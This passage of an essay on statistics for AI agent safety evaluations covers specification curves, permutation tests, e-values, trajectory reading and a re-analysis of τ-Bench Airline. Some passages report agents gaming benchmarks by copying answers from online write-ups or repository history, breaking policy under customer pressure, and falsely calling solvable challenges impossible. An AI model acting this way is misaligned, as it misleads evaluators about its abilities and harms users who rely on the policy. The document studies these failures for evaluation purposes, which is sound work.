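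Steegen and colleagues used the example of a study of whether fertility affects women's religiosity and political views differently depending on whether they are single or in a relationship. The original analysis found such an interaction for religiosity, with p = 0.012, as Tuerlinckx, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2019) recount. Steegen and colleagues repeated the analysis under 120 to 210 combinations of data-processing choices, taking the alternatives from the original researchers' earlier publications. The results varied so much that little could be concluded from the study.

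A team that invents alternatives to another team's analysis may exaggerate how much real analysts would differ. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Many Analysts, One Data Set* by giving the same football data to 29 teams with 61 analysts and asking whether referees are more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. They estimated that the odds of a red card for darker-skinned players were between 0.89 and 2.93 times the odds for lighter-skinned players, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a significant positive effect. Poldrack's *Analytic variability and multiverse analysis* describes a similar brain-imaging project in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one data set. For five of the hypotheses, between 20% and 40% of the teams reported a positive result, so a reader's conclusion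 would have depended on which team's paper they read.

Few evaluators can recruit 29 teams, but *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) describes a procedure that one team can follow. The team lists every decision the analysis requires and every reasonable option for each, then combines these options into specifications. A specification is reasonable if it fits the theory under test, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another. The team runs all the reasonable specifications, plots the results in order of size and tests them jointly.

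Simonsohn and colleagues applied the procedure to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. After the original paper appeared, the journal published four letters with alternative analyses in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues identified five decisions, such as which extreme storms to leave out and how to measure the femininity of a name, which produced 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one death fewer to 12 more. Of the estimates, 1,704 were in the predicted direction, but only 37 were significant. Readers did not have to settle the dispute between the critics and the original researchers over which analyses were valid, because even if they accepted the original treatment of storms and damages, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the effect non-significant.

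### The choices in a study of trajectories

A study of agent trajectories involves at least nine such decisions. The options below are examples, and a real study would have others.

| Decision | Defensible options |
|---|---|
| Which runs count | all runs; only runs without a server fault |
| Timeouts | safe; excluded; unsafe |
| Refusals | safe; excluded |
| Judge model | any of three models |
| Rubric | any of four wordings |
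| Threshold | clear violations only; borderline cases as well |
| Unit of analysis | each command; each run |
| Aggregation of repeated runs | share of a task's runs that failed; whether any of them failed |
| Error model | all observations independent; observations grouped by task; difference between the agents on each task |

These options combine into 3,456 specifications, but not all of them make sense. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines, advises researchers to judge whole combinations, because options that are defensible separately can be indefensible together. For example, labelling every command while treating all observations as independent would count one misjudgement many times. Removing the combinations that do both leaves 2,880.

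Reporting many analyses takes relatively little extra work, because most of the decisions affect only the arithmetic. The trajectories need to be labelled again only when the judge model, the rubric or the unit changes, which makes 24 rounds of labelling. The 200 trajectories in the example therefore require 4,800 readings by a judge and no new agent runs. When one run takes many hours, labelling it 24 times may take far less time than running it again.

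### Reading a specification curve

A specification curve has two panels. The upper panel shows the result of every specification, ordered from lowest to highest. The lower panel has a row for each option, with a mark beneath each result obtained with it. If all the marks for one option lie at the same end, that option has a large effect on the result.

For agents A and B, the upper panel would have six points, at −4.0, −2.4, +4.0, +6.0, +7.2 and +14.0. In the lower panel, the three specifications that count borderline cases would be on the left and the three that do not would be on the right. Counting borderline cases lowers the difference by about 10 points under every timeout rule. Treating timeouts as unsafe instead of safe raises it by 8 points, whether or not borderline cases count. An evaluator with time to improve only one part of the study should therefore work on the definition of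 a violation rather than collect more runs, perhaps by having several people read the 22 borderline trajectories.

The lower panel can also reveal a mistake in the analysis. Poldrack ran 48 models of the relationship between the length and depth of penguins' bills, using measurements of 333 birds from three species. Most models showed that longer bills are deeper, but some showed a significant relationship in the opposite direction, and all of those left out species. Longer bills are deeper within each species, but the relationship reverses across the whole sample because the species with longer bills tend to have shallower ones. The curve shows that the analysis needs to include species, so the two results do not deserve equal weight. The type of task could have the same effect in a comparison of agents. If A times out mostly on database tasks and the evaluator excludes timeouts, the evaluator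 is no longer comparing A and B on the same mixture of tasks.

### Testing the whole curve

Simonsohn and colleagues give a way to test whether the six results, taken together, are evidence of a difference between the agents. They shuffle the data so that no real effect can remain, then check how often the shuffled data produce a curve as extreme as the real one.

1. Before looking at the results, choose one number that summarises the curve, such as the average of the six differences. Calculate it for the real data.
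2. Toss a coin for each task. If it lands heads, swap the two agents' trajectories, so that A's becomes B's and B's becomes A's. If each agent attempted the task several times, swap the whole sets.
3. Recalculate all six specifications on the shuffled data, and then the summary number.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the summary number is at least as far from zero as it was in the real data.

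Swapping trajectories between agents within a task keeps the task's difficulty the same for both agents. Each trajectory keeps all its labels when swapped, which preserves the overlap between specifications, so the test needs no formula for their correlation. The test assumes only that either trajectory could have come from either agent if the agents did not differ.

The result depends on which tasks caused trouble for both agents, which the table of six results does not show. If there were none, 52 tasks would have one troubled trajectory each (18 clear violations, 22 borderline cases and 12 timeouts), and the coin tosses would decide which agent receives it. The real average of the six differences is +4.1 points, and about 41% of shuffles would produce an average at least that large in either direction, so by this measure the curve is no evidence of a difference.

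Counting the significant specifications cannot replace the shuffling, because the count has no fixed meaning. In this example, about 20% of shuffles produce at least one nominally significant result. An evaluator who treated one significant specification out of six as a discovery would be wrong in a fifth of all comparisons between interchangeable agents. (Part of the excess over 5% arises because the ordinary test is inaccurate for counts this small. The shuffling corrects for that too.)

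Larger curves mislead in the same way. The hurricane study had 37 significant results, but when Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the hurricanes' names 500 times, 425 of the shuffled data sets had at least as many, so the joint p-value was 0.85. Agreement about direction can also be weak evidence. In another of their examples, a field experiment in which employers received fictitious CVs, applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer replies in all 90 specifications. The p-value for this agreement was still 0.125, because specifications that share data tend to agree even when there is no effect. The convincing evidence was that 85 of the 90 results were significant, which happened in fewer than 0.2% of the shuffles.

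The evaluator also has flexibility in choosing which number summarises the curve. A second claim from the CV experiment was that Black applicants benefited less from a better CV. Testing this claim with the median effect gave p = 0.03, but the share of results in the predicted direction gave p = 0.13, and the share that were both in that direction and significant gave p = 0.16. The choice matters even more for agents A and B. If the evaluator summarises their curve by its single most significant result, only about 4% of shuffles match the real data, so the joint test is significant.

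That result does not show that A is less safe. Shuffling tests whether the two agents' trajectories are interchangeable, and they can fail to be interchangeable for reasons that have little to do with harm. A timed out ten times and B twice, and a split at least that uneven occurs by chance only about 4% of the time. The most significant specification treats timeouts as unsafe, so it largely reflects this difference in speed. An evaluator should choose the summary number in advance and not read a rejection as support for any particular specification.

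### Who decides what is defensible

Critics object that a multiverse only shifts the argument from the right analysis to the right set of analyses. In the blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, Jessica Hullman (2026) sees no reason why researchers would agree more easily on the set than on a single analysis. A dispute over teenagers' use of technology supports Hullman's point. One team ran a specification curve on three large surveys and concluded that any association between technology use and well-being was small. Another team ran its own curve on the same surveys and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being.

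An interested party can also bias the set of specifications. Suppose the company that sells A adds two slightly reworded rubrics that also count borderline cases and give the same labels. The number of specifications rises from six to twelve, the share showing A to be less safe falls from four in six to six in twelve, and the median difference falls from +5.0 points to +0.8, although the new rubrics add no information about either agent.

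Simonsohn and colleagues accept that only experts can draw up the set of analyses and that experts will disagree. They argue that the curve still separates disagreement about which analyses are valid from disagreement that arises only because evaluators reported different analyses from a set they would both accept. If two evaluators agree that borderline cases are not failures and differ only about timeouts, the curve shows that A has the higher failure rate under all three of their options. They also point out that selecting a whole family of analyses to suit a conclusion is harder than selecting one, and that researchers can register the full set in advance.

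This reply is persuasive as long as readers do not treat the share of specifications as a probability. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most frequent result is the most likely to be correct. The twelve-specification example shows why that is a mistake. It is safer to treat every result in the set as possible. The evaluator would then report that the difference lies anywhere from −4 to +14 points, before allowing for sampling error. Few authors want to publish such a vague conclusion, and Rohrer and colleagues admit that this makes it tempting to interpret the shares as probabilities.

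### Weak analyses and different questions

A poor specification can hide a real difference. Suppose a judge catches 60% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless runs. The gap it reports between two agents will on average be half the true gap, because the true gap is multiplied by 0.6 − 0.1. If an evaluator combines one excellent judge with three like this, the median of the curve will be about half the true difference, and the conclusion will look fragile only because the measurement was bad.

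To avoid this, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) recommend in *A Traveler’s Guide to the Multiverse* that researchers combine only specifications they have reason to consider equivalent, meaning specifications that measure the same thing and estimate the same effect with similar precision. If one option is clearly better, researchers should use it and drop the others. If they cannot tell, they should present the multiverse as exploratory. Short and colleagues include this in their procedure. They first collect every analysis that a reviewer would accept by itself. If the goal is to estimate a single effect, they then keep only the analyses that are interchangeable.

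Equivalence matters most when the specifications answer different questions. An analysis's estimand is the exact quantity it tries to measure. Rohrer and colleagues argue that a multiverse with several estimands cannot show how uncertain any one answer is, since different questions naturally have different answers. They cite a re-analysis of the red-card project in which the teams' results varied far less when limited to analyses that plausibly addressed the same question.

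The six specifications for A and B have this weakness. Treating timeouts as safe measures how often the agent does harm within the time limit. Excluding them measures how often it does harm in the runs it finishes, and treating them as unsafe measures how often it fails to finish safely. A hospital that needs a job done by morning should care about a different measure than a company that can restart a stalled agent. Whether to count the deletion of a backed-up file as unsafe also depends partly on what the user is willing to tolerate, which can't be determined statistically.

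So the full range from −4 to +14 is not a valid measure of uncertainty about one fact, but this objection does not justify going back to a single analysis. Published comparisons often leave the estimand unstated, so a reader who sees only "14 points safer" cannot tell which question the evaluator answered. It is better to state each question separately and run a smaller multiverse for each, varying only the arbitrary choices, such as which of several equally accurate judges to use or how to word a rubric whose meaning is settled.

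Rohrer and colleagues reach a similar view of the method in general. Gelman, who helped to introduce multiverse analysis, sees it mainly as a way to criticise a finding by showing it could have come out differently. Rohrer has instead used it to support a conclusion, in a study where, for almost every personality trait, birth order made no significant difference under the vast majority of specifications. Rohrer and colleagues consider the method valuable for both purposes, but they doubt that it can settle a question when the right analysis is unclear. Hullman adds that AI agents can now produce a multiverse for almost any paper with little of the work that used to discourage researchers. The difficult part is now deciding which variations are worth running and what they mean.

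### What formal correction costs

An evaluator who calls individual specifications significant, rather than testing the curve as a whole, has to correct for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by that number. With six specifications the threshold becomes 0.0083, so the +14-point result (p = 0.0056) remains significant.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction has a different aim. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, and it remains valid however the tests are related. With K tests and the p-values sorted from smallest to largest, it accepts the first k results, where k is the largest number for which

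p_k ≤ 0.05 × k / (K × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K))

For six tests, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0034, and the +14-point result does not meet that threshold. Simmons and colleagues rejected corrections as a general remedy partly because, unless everyone agrees on a rule for making them, the choice of correction gives researchers another way to get the answer they want.

Rognon-Vael and Rossell (2026), in *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis*, examine a newer alternative. An e-value is a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when there is no effect. It follows that an e-value of 20 or more occurs at most 5% of the time by chance, so 20 can serve as the threshold for significance. One way to convert a p-value is

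e = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²)

The +14-point result gives an e-value of 6.4, well short of 20. To reach 20, its p-value would have to be about 0.001.

E-values partly make up for this strictness by being easy to combine. The average of several e-values is itself a valid e-value for the hypothesis that none of the effects exists, even if the tests share all their data. For the six specifications, the average is 1.8, which is almost no evidence. E-values from independent data sets can be multiplied, and an evaluator may decide whether to collect the second set after seeing the first. If A and B attempted another 100 tasks and the same specification again gave 6.4, the product would be 41. The evaluator could then claim a difference under that specification, provided they had chosen it before seeing the first results, rather than afterwards because its e-value was the largest of the six.

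Correcting for multiple tests can greatly reduce power, even with a lot of data. Rognon-Vael and Rossell tested 40 associations between five uses of technology and eight measures of teenagers' well-being, with more than 8,000 complete responses for each measure. Without correction, 12 associations were significant. Seven remained significant after the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction and four with e-values. In their simulations, the two methods had similar power, though e-values had slightly less except in large multiverses. They therefore see combining evidence as the main advantage of e-values.

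They also object to testing only the median of the curve as a way to avoid the correction. The earlier finding that technology hardly mattered rested on a median across all the technologies and outcomes. Television had little or no association with most of the outcomes, but heavy internet use was associated with about four times the odds of low self-esteem, and the median hid this. Similarly, if an agent rarely deletes files but often leaks passwords, a median across types of harm could hide the leaks.

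A study with 100 runs per agent would miss many real differences even without any correction, so it should not give up much more power. It can keep most of its power by naming one specification in advance as the main test, which then needs no correction, and publishing the rest of the curve without claims of significance. Readers can still see whether the main result depends on an arbitrary choice. If it does, the next step is to look at the trajectories that the specifications classify differently, which for A and B would be the 22 borderline cases and the 12 timeouts.

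## The case for reading trajectories and re-analysing existing runs

Adding runs or specifications does not check whether each run was scored correctly. If the answer key for a task is wrong, the grader marks every repeated run against the same wrong key, and a specification curve will not reveal the error. Someone has to read the trajectories to find it. Kirgis and colleagues argue that no evaluation of an agent is credible without this step, and that reading a small set of logs closely is worth more than additional runs.

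### What a pass or a fail leaves out

Their evidence consists of cases in which the trajectories cast doubt on the score. Some agents passed without using the skill being tested. In one set of hacking exercises, agents found the answers in online write-ups, and on SWE-Bench some looked through the project's version history, which contained the later fix. In other cases, a passing score hid harmful behaviour. In a study of web agents that had to follow a written policy, the agents violated it in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

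Agents also failed for reasons that had little to do with skill. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led the evaluator METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers, accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, so it underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. The research group Transluce raised performance on a hacking benchmark by 10% just by installing Python packages that the scaffold lacked.

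More runs would not have corrected any of these errors, just as they could not correct the faulty SpreadsheetBench grader, but a small random sample of logs will usually expose a common fault. If a grader's error caused 10% of the failed runs, a random sample of 30 failures has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one such case. If the error caused only 1% of failures, the chance falls to 26%. Measuring how common the fault is takes far more reading, because 3 cases in 30 logs are compatible with a true share anywhere from 2% to 27%. Reading a few logs is therefore more useful than adding runs for finding out that a score is wrong, but not for estimating how common a fault is.

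Kirgis and colleagues answer two objections to reading trajectories. The first is that designers should build better benchmarks instead. They agree in principle, but point out that agents keep finding shortcuts that no designer foresaw. The second is that only outcomes matter, so an agent that succeeds by a shortcut has still succeeded. They reply that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and copying an answer from a website won't work on a problem nobody has solved yet.

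A stronger objection is that running a judge over long logs is expensive and the judge can be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished record is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. That is plausible, but evaluators still have to check it for each behaviour they count.

### From a vague question to a count

"Why did the agent fail?" is too broad a question for a judge to answer reliably. Kirgis and colleagues offer four principles for narrowing it:

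- **Choose what to test.** The evaluator might ask whether the score reflects capability, whether the capability carries over to real use, or whether the agent did anything dangerous. The choice sets the standard of proof. A search for deleted databases should miss as few as possible, and false alarms matter little because a person can check the handful of hits. A claim that some habit makes agents fail needs labels that are accurate in both directions.
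- **Confirm that the logs are sufficient.** Nobody can tell whether an agent cheated without the full instructions it received.
- **Check the labels against people.** The evaluator reads examples, turns the general question into necessary and sufficient conditions, and compares the judge with human labels on trajectories that played no part in writing the rubric.
- **Relate the labels to outcomes.** The evaluator counts how often the behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs, then calculates a risk ratio. If agents succeed in 20% of runs with a tool error and 50% of runs without one, the ratio is 0.4. Cheating that occurs only in failed runs cannot have inflated the score.

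*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) turns similar advice into a procedure. Its running example is an evaluation in which the models did unexpectedly badly on hacking challenges.

1. Define the purpose. The team wanted to know whether the evaluation had worked as intended.
2. Build a database of logs. They removed empty and incomplete runs, which left 1,247 trajectories.
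3. Explore. They read samples by hand and noticed agents declining steps as too dangerous. A keyword search for refusals missed those that used other words. (Good places to look include runs that hit a limit, suspiciously short successes and tasks where repeated attempts disagree.)
4. Refine the question. It became whether refusals were causing the failures.
5. Develop a scanner, their word for an automated judge. Theirs sorted each run into no refusal, partial, indirect or critical refusal.
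6. Validate it against human labels. Ideally, the people labelling know neither the scanner's answers nor the result the researcher expects.
7. Use the results, reporting figures for all the trajectories and keeping striking examples for illustration.

Two of these steps involve choices that can change the answer. Removing incomplete runs in step 2 is one of the three rules for timeouts, and the team applied it before looking at the data. An agent that stalls until it runs out of time, instead of refusing openly, would be left out of the count. During validation, the team found that some agents gave up and claimed that the challenge was impossible. They widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this and tested the new scanner on the same validation set. The second test will tend to overstate the scanner's accuracy because they had changed the rubric to fit those cases. The wider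 definition also makes it harder to distinguish refusal from inability, as the team wanted to do, since an agent that calls a challenge impossible may not know how to solve it.

### Half the tasks in an airline test

Kirgis and colleagues demonstrate their approach on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 customer-service tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow the airline's written policy. Their 13 agents attempted the tasks repeatedly. The main measure was pass^5, the share of tasks an agent solves in five out of five attempts.

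They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. In one task, for example, a customer complains about a delayed flight but does not want to change or cancel it. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key requires the agent to issue a $150 certificate, so an agent that follows the policy fails.

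Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. The paper concludes that the original benchmark understated the agents' capability by about half.

### Broken tasks or hard ones

We can calculate from the two averages how the agents did on the tasks that were left out. The paper's formula gives every task equal weight, so the pass^5 scores on all 50 tasks sum to 50 × 20.8% = 10.4. The 25 tasks that were kept contribute 25 × 40.0% = 10.0, which leaves 0.4 for the 25 faulty tasks, an average pass^5 of 1.6%. Agents succeeded five times out of five in about 135 of the 650 combinations of agent and task, and only about 5 of those involved a faulty task.

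If the faulty tasks had contributed no successes, the new average would have been 10.4/25, or 41.6%. The published 40.0% is therefore close to the highest figure that dropping half the tasks could produce.

An evaluator who dropped the 25 lowest-scoring tasks without reading any of them would get an average between 40.0% and 41.6% on the rest. The average could not be below 40.0%, because the selection in the paper already achieves that. This method would have given almost exactly the published result even if every task had been sound. We would expect the rise if the dropped tasks were broken, but also if someone had chosen them for their low scores.

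It therefore matters who knew the scores, and at what stage. Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively often, and used these patterns to write the rubric. Two judge models then assessed whether each result should have counted as correct. According to the main text, the judges did not receive the result, but according to an appendix, they received only failed runs, and their rubric began with a check that the run had failed. One judge flagged 35 tasks and the other flagged 33, and the researchers settled on 25 after checking each one by hand.

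The procedure was therefore not blind to outcomes. It was also one-sided. Judges who examine only failures can find that a grader is too strict but not that it is too lenient, so corrections could only raise the scores.

Still, one pattern in the initial search helps separate broken tasks from hard ones. If strong agents fail a task more often than weak agents do, difficulty is an unlikely explanation. A much better explanation is that the answer key penalises agents for following the policy.

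Single attempts give a less extreme picture than pass^5. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe the larger evaluation that the case study draws on in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Their public dashboard shows 13 agents, probably the same ones as in the case study, on all 50 tasks in *τ-bench (airline, original)* and on 26 of them in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. A team at Amazon, discussed below, had found the other 24 faulty.

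| Measure | All 50 tasks | Tasks kept | Tasks dropped | Highest possible average for the tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass^5, with 25 tasks dropped | 20.8% | 40.0% | 1.6% | 41.6% |
| Single attempts, with 24 tasks dropped | 44.4% | 62.0% | 25.3% | 85.3% |

So agents passed about a quarter of their attempts at the tasks Amazon faulted. GPT-5.2, for instance, scored 51.6% on the full set and 67.7% on the 26 tasks, which implies about 34% on the others. The faulted tasks were far from impossible, but they look impossible under pass^5 because it counts a task as failed if any of five attempts fails, which will often happen when the instructions are ambiguous.

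Some of those passes may be misleading. When the answer key requires a forbidden refund or cancellation, the agent passes by breaking the policy. An evaluator interested in safety would want to count that pass as a violation.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that the agents' stated confidence matched their results much better on the 26 tasks. Faulty answer keys would explain this, because they make a confident and correct agent look overconfident. But dropping hard tasks on which agents really are overconfident would have the same effect.

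### The same tasks reviewed by another team

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Amazon had already reviewed every task in the same benchmark by hand for *SABER: Small Actions, Big Errors*, and published corrections to 24 of the 50 airline tasks. (Their SABER is a safeguard for agents, unrelated to the safety benchmark of that name.) Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing their own analysis, and they compare their list with the earlier one in an appendix.

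The teams agreed on 41 tasks, judging 20 faulty and 21 sound. If each team had picked at random as many tasks as it marked faulty, the two lists would share about 12. The larger overlap is good evidence that both teams were responding to something real, though it could be partly because both paid more attention to tasks that agents failed.

Kirgis and colleagues flagged five tasks that Amazon's team did not. One had a grading error, two had a simulated customer who strayed from the intended request, and two had answer keys that broke the policy. One of those two answer keys calls for a certificate without a change or cancellation. A task that both teams flagged has the same fault, so Amazon's team probably overlooked this one. Amazon's team flagged four tasks that Kirgis and colleagues did not.

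The disagreement affects the headline figure. If an evaluator dropped only the 20 tasks that both teams considered faulty, 30 would remain. These include the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues kept, with about 130 perfect results, and five more with at most 5 perfect results in total. With 13 agents there are 390 agent-task combinations, so the average pass^5 would be between 130/390 and 135/390, or 33% to 35%. This is still much higher than 20.8%, but the gain is about a third smaller than reported.

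The Amazon team also repaired the faulty tasks and retested agents on all 50, which is more informative than dropping tasks. GPT-5 rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 51.3% to 72.1%, and Qwen3-Thinking from 49.3% to 58.5%, each averaged over three runs. Because no task was left out, selecting easy tasks cannot explain these gains. If the original tasks had merely been hard, correcting the answer keys should have made little difference.

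However, the repairs made some tasks easier. The team found that 31 of the 50 sets of instructions lacked detail, so it expanded them. Clearer instructions help any agent, so part of the gain may come from that rather than from fairer grading.

The same repairs raised GPT-5's score by the equivalent of 17 tasks and Qwen3-Thinking's by fewer than five, moving GPT-5 from last of the three to first. The claim that the benchmark understated the agents' capability by half assumes that agents would do as well on the repaired tasks as they did on the others, which looks doubtful for Qwen3-Thinking given its small gain.

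The benchmark's maintainers have since made their own corrections. Future AGI's *tau bench explained* describes a 2026 version with more than 75 fixes across the whole benchmark, including the removal of incorrect expected actions and impossible constraints. There is strong evidence that a large share of the original airline tasks were faulty, but much weaker evidence that agents were twice as capable as their scores suggested.

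### A fourfold difference on 13 tasks

Kirgis and colleagues also used the trajectories to study how often agents give in to pressure to break policy, which the benchmark does not score. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer is told to press the agent for something the policy forbids. A judge identified the runs in which the agent gave in. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

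The text of the paper gives neither the two rates nor an interval for the ratio. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, which makes 13 × 5 = 65 runs per model, and this is enough to work out what the uncertainty would be for different rates. If the models gave in a and b times in n runs each, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio a/b is approximately

√(1/a + 1/b − 2/n)

This assumes that the runs are independent, but runs of the same task tend to resemble each other, especially here, because the evaluators set the temperature to zero where they could. With a within-task correlation of 0.5, which is in the range Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA, 65 runs provide as much information as about 22 independent ones, so the variance triples.

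| Runs in which each model gave in, out of 65 | 95% interval for the ratio, independent runs | 95% interval, correlation of 0.5 within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 0.5 to 35 | 0.1 to 170 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.9 to 18 | 0.3 to 55 |
| 20 and 5 | 1.6 to 10 | 0.8 to 20 |
| 40 and 10 | 2.2 to 7.3 | 1.4 to 11 |

The ratio is 4 in every row. If persuasion was rare, the data are compatible with no difference between the models, or even with Gemini being easier to persuade. If GPT-4 Turbo gave in more than half the time, it very probably is the more easily persuaded of the two, but the true ratio could be well below 4. (The approximation is rough for the smallest counts. Both models attempted the same tasks, which could narrow the last column somewhat.)

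The choice of example adds to the uncertainty. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, and the paper presents this one because the contrast is stark. A gap chosen for its size from many noisy comparisons will tend to shrink when someone repeats the test. The case study does show that two agents with similar scores can behave differently under pressure, which is worth investigating, but it does not support the paper's suggestion that one of them would fail catastrophically with real customers.

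### What can go wrong when the runs already exist

Re-analysis is attractive because someone else has already paid for the runs. A common source is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent evaluations run from Princeton. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the cost of 242 of its evaluations at about $46,000. An analyst with a new question can use the logs and pay little more than the cost of a judge.

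But the analyst has no control over which runs exist. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses 29,923 trajectories from the same leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. Only nine of the models appear on every benchmark, and many combinations of model and scaffold are missing or have fewer runs than others. If people mostly used one scaffold with strong models, its average score will be high whether or not the scaffold is any good.

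Public data also change. The leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page reports that in December 2025 its maintainers withdrew all results for one scaffold because the scaffold's worked examples for the agent included test tasks. Anyone who analysed those runs earlier was studying agents that had seen some of the answers.

Even a few missing logs can matter. Suppose a developer releases 180 of 200 trajectories, and 9 of these (5%) contain a violation. Depending on the other 20 runs, the true rate among all 200 could be anywhere from 4.5% (9 of 200) to 14.5% (29 of 200). If the developer withheld logs because they were embarrassing, the true rate is closer to 14.5%.

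Selecting tasks by their outcomes creates two problems. Suppose 50 tasks are equally difficult, and each of 13 agents has a 20.8% chance of a perfect result on each task. Some tasks will have more perfect results than others by chance. An analyst who keeps the 25 with the most will find an average of about 30% on the same runs, although nothing is wrong with the other 25. On fresh runs, the average would return to 20.8%. But if the dropped tasks are harder, the higher average will persist on fresh runs, and the analyst may take this as confirmation that the dropped tasks were broken.

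Searching logs for explanations carries the same risk of false positives as choosing among specifications. An analyst who reads a set of logs for behaviours that might explain failure, and then tests those behaviours on the same logs, is using the same data to choose the tests and to run them. Dubois and colleagues designed their procedure mainly for existing logs, and they caution that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence.

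### Blind review and fresh runs

Outcome-blind review helps prevent reviewers from mistaking hard tasks for broken ones. For τ-Bench, reviewers would receive the instructions, policy, database and answer key for all 50 tasks, without any scores, and decide which tasks are faulty. If they need trajectories to see how the simulated customer behaves, they should get a mixture of passed and failed runs with the results removed. Nobody would look up how the agents did until the list of faulty tasks was final. A task that most agents fail would then stay in the test unless a reviewer had found a specific fault in it.

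Reviewers can then correct the answer keys and regrade the existing trajectories instead of dropping the tasks. This keeps all 50 tasks, requires no new runs and leaves the instructions as the agents saw them. Regrading can also turn an undeserved pass into a failure, which dropping tasks never does. It works well for a wrong answer key, but not for an ambiguous request or a broken tool, because the agent might have acted differently if the task had been sound.

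Dropping tasks also makes the score less precise. For an agent that matches the averages, the standard error of pass^5 for new tasks of this kind is √(0.208 × 0.792/50), or 5.7 points, on the full set. On the 25 remaining tasks it is √(0.4 × 0.6/25), or 9.8 points. The new score is more valid, but an evaluator who reports only the new average hides the larger standard error.

Fresh runs guard against lucky results and against testing a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it. The analyst uses old trajectories to form the hypothesis and write the rubric, then tests both on new ones. If new runs are too expensive, the analyst can set aside half of the existing logs before reading any. The split should be by task, since another run of a task the analyst has already studied is not really new. Testing on half the tasks makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large, so this is worthwhile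 only if the analyst expects a fairly large effect.

Expense is a poor reason to avoid new runs on short tasks like these. The leaderboard lists a pass of GPT-5 through all 50 airline tasks at $23.83, so five new passes would cost about $120. To find out whether one model gives in more readily than another, it would be much better to spend a few hundred dollars on new tasks in which customers press for exceptions than to study the same 13 tasks further. When one run takes a day and costs thousands of dollars, an evaluator may have only existing trajectories, and blind review is then the main protection available.

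## The case for one statistical model of all the runs

Existing runs are often unbalanced because nobody planned them as a single study, so plain averages compare agents on different mixes of tasks. Suppose agents A and B both fail in 30% of runs on hard tasks and 10% of runs on easy ones. If A has 80 runs on hard tasks and 20 on easy ones, it fails in 26% of its runs. If B has 20 on hard tasks and 80 on easy ones, it fails in 14%. A then looks almost twice as dangerous as B, even though they fail at the same rate on each kind of task.

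Supporters of statistical modelling would fit one equation to all the runs, with separate terms for agents, tasks and judges. If the agents share enough tasks, the fit attributes A's extra failures to the harder tasks. The model uses every run to produce one answer with one error bar, whereas averaging ignores which task each run belongs to and a specification curve lists many answers without combining them.

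### The equation

Let y be 1 if a judge labels a run as a failure and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of that label for agent a, task t and judge j. A simple hierarchical logistic model is

y ~ Bernoulli(p)

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α_a + u_t + v_at + w_j

u_t ~ Normal(0, σ_task²), v_at ~ Normal(0, σ_pair²), w_j ~ Normal(0, σ_judge²)

The left side of the second line is the logarithm of the odds of failure, which statisticians call the logit. Unlike a probability, which has to stay between 0 and 1, a logit can take any value, so the model can add the terms together. α_a is the agent's general tendency to fail, and u_t is how much riskier the task is than a typical one. v_at allows an agent to be unusually bad at a particular task, and w_j is the judge's strictness. If α_a is −2 and the other terms are zero, the agent fails in 12% of runs. With u_t = 1 it fails in 27%, and with u_t = −1 it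 fails in 5%.

The model is hierarchical because the task terms come from a shared distribution, whose spread σ_task the analyst estimates from the same runs. In a Bayesian fit, the analyst also gives each unknown a prior, a distribution of the values that seem plausible before seeing the data. Combining the priors with the data produces a posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval from this posterior contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and the priors are right.

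If three judges label the same trajectory, the model's equation needs another term for that trajectory, or it will count the three labels as three separate runs. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* presents a framework of this kind for estimating the judges' reliability and answering the main research question in the same analysis.

An evaluator can easily misreport the result of such a fit. If α_a is −3, the agent fails in 4.7% of runs on a typical task. But if σ_task is 2, its average failure rate across all tasks is about 13%, because the risky tasks raise the average more than the safe ones lower it. A safety report should normally give the average across all tasks.

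### How similar tasks inform each other

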